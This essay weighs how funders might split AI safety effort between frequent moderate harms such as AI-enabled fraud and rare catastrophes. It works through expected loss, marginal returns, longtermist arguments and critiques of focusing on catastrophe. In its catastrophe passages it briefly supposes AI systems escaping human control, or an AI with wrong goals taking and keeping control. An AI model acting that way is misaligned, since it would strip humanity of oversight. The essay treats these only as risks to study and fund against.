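# Dividing AI safety research effort between frequent moderate harms and rare catastrophes

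## AI harms by frequency and severity, and the effort to be divided

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Some of these harms are small and happen every day: a fraudster clones a relative's voice, a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a screening program turns down a qualified applicant. Others have never happened, and may never happen, but would kill millions of people if they did. Philanthropic funders, governments and the companies that build AI have limited resources for prevention, so money spent on one kind of harm is often unavailable for the other. People who take both kinds seriously still disagree about how to divide the effort.

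Foundations and governments fund AI safety research at universities and non-profit organisations, while AI companies and public institutes employ their own research staff. Nearly all of these researchers need computing power to train, probe and test models. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, measures effort in dollars a year or in full-time staff, using whichever represents more resources when a problem absorbs both. Computing power has a market price, so it can also be counted in dollars. Dollars are only a rough measure of effort, though, because moving funds from payment fraud to pathogens does not give a fraud specialist expertise in pathogens.

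### From everyday fraud to a million deaths

A moderate harm here means one that is limited in each case but frequent. AI-enabled fraud is the best-counted example. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 listed AI-related scams separately for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats that sum as a minimum, which seems right, since a victim has to notice the fraud, report it and recognise that AI played a part. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true American cost for the year at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's equivalents, so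 the AI figure is probably scaled up from complaints and not measured independently. Many moderate harms are smaller than fraud, and nobody counts them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who suffers minor harm after following a model's faulty advice.

Severe harms fall between moderate harms and catastrophes. One 2018 incident harmed the passengers and crew of an airliner, and it has a rating of 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm in an AI incident database maintained by MIT researchers. A more recent case is harder to classify. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used autonomous AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. One such breach might count as a moderate harm, but the whole campaign could amount to something worse, depending on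 what the hacker took or damaged.

From here on, "catastrophe" means a single event or process with losses on the scale of a million deaths. AI has not caused one, so any example is hypothetical. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes people using AI to help design a novel pathogen, and illustrates how deadly a pandemic can be with the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Insurers also worry about the collapse of critical infrastructure and about AI systems escaping human control. Sources set different thresholds for a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also counts a financial loss above $100 billion, and laws tend to set a much lower threshold.

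An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, is worse still. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from lesser catastrophes by whether humanity can recover. Survivors of a pandemic can rebuild and prepare better for the next one, but extinction leaves no one to do either.

### The severity distribution

The severity distribution is how often harms of each size occur, or how often people expect them to occur. Its tail is the rare, most severe end. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the database with the airliner case, gives a partial picture of this distribution. It rates ten types of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harms, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The "catastrophic" label describes reported incidents and does not mean a million deaths. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia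 and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5.

The tracker is unreliable for both the smallest and the most severe harms. A language model reads news reports and assigns the ratings, a method that TIME described as not yet fully validated. Few small frauds make the news, so the tracker must miss most of the smallest harms. It also cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened, however likely one may be next year.

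The distribution of harms also changes over time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems that act on their own, think the upper bound of incident severity is rising. They cite a series of cases, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits by 2025, and attribute the trend to capabilities improving faster than reliability. A handful of court cases is thin evidence for a trend, and the yearly growth in AI users would by itself produce worse cases. The cases are still a reason not to estimate next year's rare, severe harms from last year's incidents.

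### Expected loss

To compare a common small harm with a rare huge one, analysts usually begin with expected loss: the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed. With losses L₁, L₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 billion has an expected loss of $5 million, the same as losing $5 million for certain. Multiplying probability by loss in this way is standard in work on AI risk. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the probability of an error, malfunction or exploit multiplied by the expected impact.

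Severity ratings cannot be added up to give total harm. As Giudici and colleagues point out, the tracker's ratings rank harms but do not measure how much worse one is than another. If a financial harm rated 5 costs 100 times as much as one rated 1, the 10 top-rated incidents together cost slightly less than the 1,166 at the bottom. If it costs 10,000 times as much, the same 10 incidents cost about 86 times as much as the 1,166. Estimating how much of the harm comes from the rare, most severe incidents requires figures for losses in dollars or lives, which the records mostly lack.

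Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Ranking by expected harm is sensible, but allocating in proportion to it is more doubtful, because the size of a problem doesn't determine how far spending can reduce it. If no research could reduce some enormous expected harm, research money spent on it would be wasted.

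### What the next dollar prevents

A funder needs to know the marginal return, which is the harm prevented by the next dollar or hour. It differs from the average return because the best opportunities are usually taken first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Donors have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life. A donor who relied on the average over the whole period would greatly overestimate what the next donation could achieve.

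*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) explains how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applied the idea to global health. A funder might have to choose between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria kills far more children, and a season of preventive medicine costs only $5 to $6.50 per child, so the money goes to malaria first. As the funder spends more on malaria, the cheapest chances to save a life run out and the marginal return falls. Once the next dollar would save no more lives in malaria than in cancer, the funder begins to pay for both. The rule is to keep moving money towards the higher marginal return until the returns are equal.

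Marginal returns are hard to observe directly, particularly in research, so funders often build an estimate from three factors. Holden Karnofsky devised the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which an EA Forum entry sets out:

- **Importance** is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
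- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage increase in resources that one more person or dollar brings.

Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The two middle quantities cancel, leaving the marginal return. The third factor is high when few others work on the problem. An extra $10,000 raises total spending by 1% if others spend $1 million, but by only 0.001% if they spend $1 billion.

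Cotton-Barratt reached almost the same product by a different route, without intending to. He considers a research problem of unknown difficulty on which people have already spent z dollars. If one more dollar has a k/z chance of solving it this year, for some constant k, and solving it a year earlier is worth B, then that dollar is worth kB/z. Here B is the importance, k the tractability and 1/z the neglectedness. For quick estimates, he uses a variant that replaces z with yearly spending. In his example of nuclear fusion, he assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that fusion power would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that the chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold is 50%. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar. He offers this estimate as a first pass that might justify a more careful calculation.

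The factors are easy to misuse. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, carefully chosen problem tends to look better than a broad one, as "malaria" does next to "global health", because someone has already picked the promising part. This can happen when a funder compares "AI-enabled voice fraud" with "catastrophic risk from AI", or "engineered pandemics" with "present harms". Neglectedness is also hard to judge because much of the relevant work is indirect. Banks, for example, spend money on stopping fraud whether or not AI is involved. 80,000 Hours usually counts only effort aimed directly at the problem, and lowers its estimate of tractability where indirect work has already used up the easier options. A funder can either count indirect work or exclude it in this way, provided that it uses the same method for both sides of the comparison.

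### Why returns might follow a logarithm

To decide where to spend one more dollar, a funder only needs to know the marginal return in each area. To divide a large budget, the funder also needs to know how quickly those returns fall as spending increases. A common assumption is that benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of total spending prevents about the same amount of additional harm.

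Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. It applies to a field with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, where about as many problems cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million. It also assumes that harder problems are not, on the whole, more valuable. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the first group costs roughly a tenth as much as the second and yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore produces about the same benefit, and so does each doubling.

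Returns to research effort are roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them at once. The marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the marginal return after 200 units, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

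The approximation can fail when a field is just beginning or nearly finished, or when one discovery is worth far more than the next. It may well fail for research on catastrophes, if a single reliable method for controlling very capable AI would be worth more than everything else the field produces. Other work has almost no diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a heap of rubbish from a back garden, where each load costs about the same and how much others have already spent hardly matters. Some work on moderate harms, such as reviewing reported scams one by one, seems more like hauling rubbish than like research.

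### An invented allocation problem

The following problem is invented, and its figures are round numbers, not estimates. They illustrate what a funder would do under each view of how to divide the effort.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between work on moderate harms and work on catastrophes. Moderate harms cost $10 billion a year. (For comparison, the Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion figure covers only fraud in the United States.) A catastrophe would kill one million people. The funder values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion.

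Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. The funder's credence, or degree of belief, is 5% that the yearly probability is 1%, 50% that it is 0.1%, and 45% that it is 0.001%.

Other people already spend $300 million on moderate harms and $100 million on catastrophes. If the funder adds x dollars to one of these areas, the addition prevents a yearly loss of

A × ln((s + x)/s)

where s is what others spend in that area and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction (s + x)/s is the factor by which total spending grows. A is a dollar amount that sets how much prevention a given proportional increase buys. When the funder's money doubles the total, the logarithm is about 0.69, so the addition prevents 0.69 × A. For moderate harms A is $200 million. For catastrophes it is $1,000 million, $100 million or $1 million, depending on which probability is the true one.

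For a small increase, the logarithm of the growth factor nearly equals the increase itself. Raising total spending by 1%, which costs s/100, therefore prevents about A/100 of loss. Dividing the loss prevented by the cost gives a return of A/s on the first dollar. The derivative of the formula, A/(s + x), also equals A/s when x is zero.

| | Credence | Expected yearly loss | A | Others' spending (s) | Loss prevented by the first dollar (A/s) |
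|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harms | – | $10 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $0.67 |
| Catastrophe, 1% a year | 5% | $100 billion | $1,000 million | $100 million | $10.00 |
| Catastrophe, 0.1% a year | 50% | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $1.00 |
| Catastrophe, 0.001% a year | 45% | $100 million | $1 million | $100 million | $0.01 |

A/s is another way to write the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the expected loss, and neglectedness is 1/s. Tractability is A as a share of the expected loss, which is 2% for moderate harms and 1% for catastrophes in every scenario. A 1% increase in effort therefore removes 0.02% of the loss from moderate harms, or 0.01% of the expected loss from catastrophes. For moderate harms, the product is $10 billion × 2% ÷ $300 million, or 67 cents.

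If the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the two expected losses are equal, at $10 billion each. Dividing the money in proportion to expected harm would then give each area $50 million. But the first dollar spent on catastrophes prevents $1.00 of expected loss, while the first dollar spent on moderate harms prevents 67 cents. Moderate harms are twice as tractable in the invented figures, but they receive three times as much money from other funders. The return on catastrophe spending falls as the funder spends more, and after $50 million the next dollar prevents 67 cents of loss, the same as the first dollar for moderate harms.

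The return on the first dollar of catastrophe research varies by a factor of a thousand across the three scenarios. Tractability and neglectedness are the same in all of them, so only the probability of catastrophe causes this variation. If the funder weights each scenario's expected loss by its credence in that scenario, the average is $10.045 billion a year, almost exactly the cost of moderate harms. About $5 billion of that comes from the 1% scenario, to which the funder assigns a credence of 5%. Lowering that credence to 1% and moving the difference to the lowest-probability scenario would reduce the average to about $6 billion.

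The set-up counts only one year's losses, so research whose benefits last for a decade is worth more than the table implies, and returns below a dollar are no reason for the funder to keep the money. It also assumes that others will spend the same amounts whatever the funder does, which Cotton-Barratt calls unresponsive funding and thinks roughly right in the short term. The catastrophe in the set-up kills a million people, but a funder who also fears extinction, and who counts the generations that would never live, would replace the $10 trillion with a far larger number.

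## The case for concentrating on catastrophes

People who would put most of the effort into catastrophes usually argue from expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A catastrophe may be unlikely, but it would be so large that spending money to make it slightly less likely would prevent more harm, on average, than spending the same money elsewhere. Almost everyone accepts the multiplication but people disagree about the numbers that go into it, starting with the size of the loss. Some proponents count everyone who might ever live, while others count only people alive today, which gives a far smaller loss but needs fewer controversial assumptions.

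### Counting future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version of this argument in 2013, which Thorstad (2023) criticises in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live here at any one time for the next billion years. If each life lasts a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

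*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates how many lives $100 can save. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of anything people do today is its effect on the far future. The paper uses insecticide-treated bed nets as a comparison, since they save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Its main estimate of the number of people still to live is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds. A "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ excludes both possibilities and assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 for different estimates of the future population.

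| Work | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety still beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting one. They regard these figures as very conservative, but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. AI safety would still come out ahead if the effect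 were a thousand times smaller.

The argument does not depend on the disputed premise that it is bad if future people never exist, because an AI catastrophe need not end humanity. A dictator might use AI to rule indefinitely, or an AI system with the wrong goals might take and keep control. In both cases, a vast number of beings could live bad lives. Thornley, in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, points out that preventing such a future matters even to people who care about making lives good but not about making more good lives.

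Greaves and MacAskill's claim is about the next dollar at today's level of spending. They are not sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best work of this kind.

### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument leads to policies voters would reject. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept almost any burden on its citizens to reduce the risk very slightly. It might cut pensions and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. They therefore set future generations aside and use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety.

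They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, 5,000 times the threshold of one million used here. Their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics in *The Precipice* (2020), and at 5% for full-scale nuclear war in a podcast interview. Combined, these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

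Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of preventive measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

where $7 million is the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on a statistical life. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The package passes. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

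The cautious version has a smaller margin for error than it seems to. If the package lowered the probability by 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would no longer pay for itself. The 0.1 figure is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible, but there is no data to refute someone who finds one in three thousand more plausible.

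Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for defences against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures also have a justification that AI work lacks, one that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost per year.

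Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't show that catastrophes should get all the money. Counting lives worldwide, cutting the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than American regulators are willing to spend to save a life, but 20 times what it costs to save one with bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety lead to the same problem if only people alive today count. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, $100 would save 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third as many as it would through bed nets. The present-generation argument is a much stronger case for governments spending more on catastrophes than for a philanthropist spending on nothing else.

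Shulman and Thornley think that a longtermist government would gain little by going beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports, because the most effective measures already pass that test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose that one measure halves the chance of an engineered outbreak and another halves the chance that such an outbreak would destroy civilisation. If the overall risk of civilisation being destroyed this way starts at 1%, the first measure adopted removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

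### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the $10 million that American agencies typically place on a life. At that value, escaping a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). In the model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. At the best division,

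s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on prevention and δ is the risk. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V as rough lower bounds. The right-hand side is then 1.8%, so the society should spend a little under 2% of its GDP.

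The full model lets η and δ change with spending. In the baseline case, prevention can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk was too small or prevention too ineffective. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts the amount at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

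These results look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model appears to count only one year of lost consumption against the lives saved, although the spending lasts ten years. If it counted all ten, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero, because even the first dollar would return less than a dollar of benefit.

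This problem doesn't undermine Jones's starting point, that people should be willing to pay a great deal to escape a 1% risk of death. How much to spend then depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and assumptions about that vary widely. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in nine million. Shulman and Thornley's package averages one in 400,000 per $1 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill assume one in 100,000 for AI safety. These figures are all assumptions about somewhat different catastrophes, but that difference hardly explains a ninetyfold gap.

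### The expected-value solution of the invented problem

The funder with $100 million has the probabilities and returns that real funders lack, so it can simply calculate. Its three scenarios average out to a yearly catastrophe probability of about 0.1%, half of it from the 5% credence in the worst one. The average of A is $100.45 million for catastrophes, compared with $200 million for moderate harms. If the funder gives x million dollars to catastrophes and the rest to moderate harms, the next dollar prevents

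- 100.45 ÷ (100 + x) dollars of expected loss from catastrophes
- 200 ÷ (400 − x) dollars of loss from moderate harms

The two are equal, at about 60 cents, when x is 67, so the best split is about $67 million for catastrophes and $33 million for moderate harms.

| Catastrophes / moderate harms | Catastrophe loss prevented per year | Moderate loss prevented per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67 million / $33 million | $51.6 million | $20.8 million | $72.4 million |
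| $100 million / nothing | $69.6 million | – | $69.6 million |
| Nothing / $100 million | – | $57.5 million | $57.5 million |

In maximising expected value, the funder splits its money between the two areas only because returns diminish. After the first $51 million goes to research on catastrophes, an extra dollar does as much expected good when spent on moderate harms, and the funder spends about two dollars on them for each further dollar on catastrophes. A donor with only $1 million would never reach that point and should give all of it to research on catastrophes. Small donors who maximise expected value should therefore concentrate their money more often than large ones, even when they agree on all the facts.

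A large funder should also concentrate if the average probability of a catastrophe is far enough from 0.1% a year. Above about 0.13%, even the hundred-millionth dollar does more good against catastrophes, so the whole budget should go to them. Below 0.05%, it should all go to moderate harms. Those limits are close together for a quantity that nobody can measure. If the funder raised its credence in the worst scenario from 5% to a little over 8%, and lowered its credence in the mildest one to match, it would give everything to catastrophes. If it moved the whole 5% to the mildest scenario instead, catastrophes would get less than $1 million. About $66 million of the $67 million for catastrophes therefore depends on a 5% credence. Getting the split somewhat wrong matters little, however, because by the funder's own estimates, giving everything to catastrophes prevents only 4% less loss than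 the best split.

The answer changes again if the catastrophe might kill everyone. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a one-in-24,000 chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction is enough to justify spending the whole budget on catastrophes. This assumes that the funder's money lowers the chance of extinction in the same proportion as the chance of a lesser catastrophe. Under the same assumption, a chance of one in 300 million is enough if 10¹⁴ future lives also count, so a longtermist funder would have to be almost certain that humanity would survive before spending anything on fraud.

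### Risk in later centuries

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are the number Earth could hold if humanity survived for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates that for even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction has to be no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put it at 15 to 20% for this century. Bostrom's reduction sounds tiny because it applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years. To achieve it, people would have to make every century about a hundred thousand times safer than those longtermists believe this one to be.

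People alive today can lower the risk of extinction in their own century, but the benefit depends on how long humanity survives afterwards. Thorstad calls neglecting the other dangers humanity faces "ignoring background risk". Suppose the risk is r in every century and each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, this equals the value of four centuries of human life, however many people Earth could support. Cutting this century's risk by an amount f adds vf/r. Eliminating this century's risk makes f equal to r, so it adds v, the value of a single century of human life.

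Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that averting one particular catastrophe is less valuable if existential risk stays high, because humanity probably won't last long in any case. Yet longtermists often cite high estimates of existential risk as a reason to work on it.

Accounting for background risk can greatly reduce the estimated value of preventing catastrophes. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, which put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved under one set of assumptions. If background risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for global health charities. In Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate for AI safety, a background risk of 20% per century cuts the number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to about 40 billion.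 The number of lives saved per $100 then falls from 100 to 0.04, which is not much better than bed nets. At 1% per century, $100 saves one life, which is still 40 times better than bed nets.

Defenders of the longtermist argument can reply that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad considers this poorly supported. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) answers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a chance of near-zero future risk is enough, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, and gives a 1% chance to its falling to 0.01% after this century. That 1% adds about 100 centuries to the expected future, which would otherwise last four centuries. With that addition, AI safety again saves one life per $100. Background risk is a strong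 objection if one is sure that the world will remain dangerous, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that.

Thorstad's third correction concerns population. He cites demographic projections in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Wars and famines that leave most people alive could also greatly reduce the number of future lives. This is a reason to care more about catastrophes short of extinction, but it does little to strengthen the case for working on everyday fraud.

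Almost none of this affects the present-generation argument. Eight billion deaths are the same loss whether humanity would otherwise have lasted four more centuries or ten thousand. Background risk still matters slightly, because some of the people saved from one catastrophe would die in another. If Thorstad's pessimistic figures are right, the stakes in the two arguments do not differ greatly, since 40 billion future lives are only five times the number of people alive today.

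### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A drawback of the reply to Thorstad is that it can justify spending money on a tiny chance of success. A 1% credence in a long future, multiplied by a one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion averts a catastrophe, is one in ten million. If the future is big enough, spending the money still has the higher expected value, and if it is bigger still, the same is true at one in ten trillion. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that for any certain benefit, and any probability however small, some sufficiently large prize makes the gamble better. In *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, Harris gives the example of a donor with £1,500 to spend. Most people would spend it on mosquito nets that will probably save a life, rather than on a project to simulate brains that is probably physically impossible but would be worth an astronomical amount if it worked.

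It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with the gamble. Start with the certainty of saving 1,000 lives. Swapping it for a 99.9% chance of saving a million looks like an improvement. So does a second swap that again gives up a thousandth of the remaining probability for a prize a thousand times larger, and a third. After 20,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way out is unpleasant:

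- Someone who is reckless accepts the whole chain, and gives up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous.
- Someone who is timid stops somewhere along the way, and so turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Anyone else has to deny that a series of improvements makes the last option better than the first.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for accepting fanaticism. People who reject it must either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their rankings of gambles also depend on distant events their choice cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the most serious objections to their view. According to Thornley, they tentatively answer that rejecting fanaticism may be worse, and that the probabilities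 in their argument may not be small enough to raise the problem.

The second answer is better for AI safety, provided the one-in-100,000 figure is roughly right. Wilkinson's defence is less useful to a funder than it may appear. It gives a reason to respect a very small probability once someone has established it, but no reason to believe that a particular grant has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the future, rather than no chance or an equal chance of making things worse. When 10²⁴ lives are at stake, almost any positive guess at the probability will justify the grant.

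The present-generation argument also depends on small probabilities. The hypothetical funder's $67 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 190,000 each year, so it will almost certainly not prevent one. The other $33 million reliably prevents $20.8 million of fraud and other moderate harms every year. If the funder treated every probability below one in 100,000 as zero, it would spend all $100 million on reducing moderate harms.

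Ignoring a risk just because its probability is small would be strange. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a risk of roughly one in three million per person per day, and wearing a seat belt on any given day is still sensible. The stakes are also limited if the argument counts only people alive today, since a catastrophe cannot kill more than those eight billion people. A funder who counts only them can outright reject fanaticism (letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate decisions) and still spend most of its money on catastrophes.

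## The case for putting present harms first

Many people who study the harms AI already causes don't trust estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, or don't think effort should be divided by multiplying those estimates by the expected losses. They made their case most prominently in 2023, in response to two public warnings. In March, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI models. In May, AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

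The March letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They attributed AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", according to a summary of their statement on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. That June, the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its conclusion included the line "Fearmongering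 narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which Price and Connelly (2023) quote in *Nature and the Machines*, a criticism of the editorial.

Some later versions of this argument give more weight to catastrophes. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks for now, but it also says policymakers should understand the existential threat.

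### Documented harms and estimated catastrophes

Present harms have identifiable victims, dates and financial losses, while no AI catastrophe has happened. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, describe AI's risks as "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, that expected-loss calculations work best with frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin flips. The probability of an AI catastrophe comes instead from expert opinion about something unprecedented. Multiplying that probability by an almost unlimited number of future lives produces a huge figure that can be mistaken for a measurement.

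This argument is good as an objection to false precision but weaker as a reason to work on present harms, because a harm can be large even if nobody can measure it. A funder that ignores a risk for lack of data is in effect guessing that its probability is zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share many of these doubts but favour policies that would work under many different forecasts. Present harms are not well measured either, but estimates of American losses to AI-enabled fraud differ only by a factor of seven, while the invented funder's catastrophe scenarios differ by a factor of a thousand.

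Price and Connelly, who have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reply with a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after officials overrode engineers' warnings about seals that failed in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster, but that was weak evidence against the engineers' estimate, which implied a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

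Waiting for evidence about AI has the same problem. Suppose the hypothetical funder sees ten years pass without a catastrophe. If the true probability were 1% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of ten such years. The funder's credence in the 1% scenario should therefore fall only from 5% to about 4.6%, and the observation most likely to settle the question would be a catastrophe.

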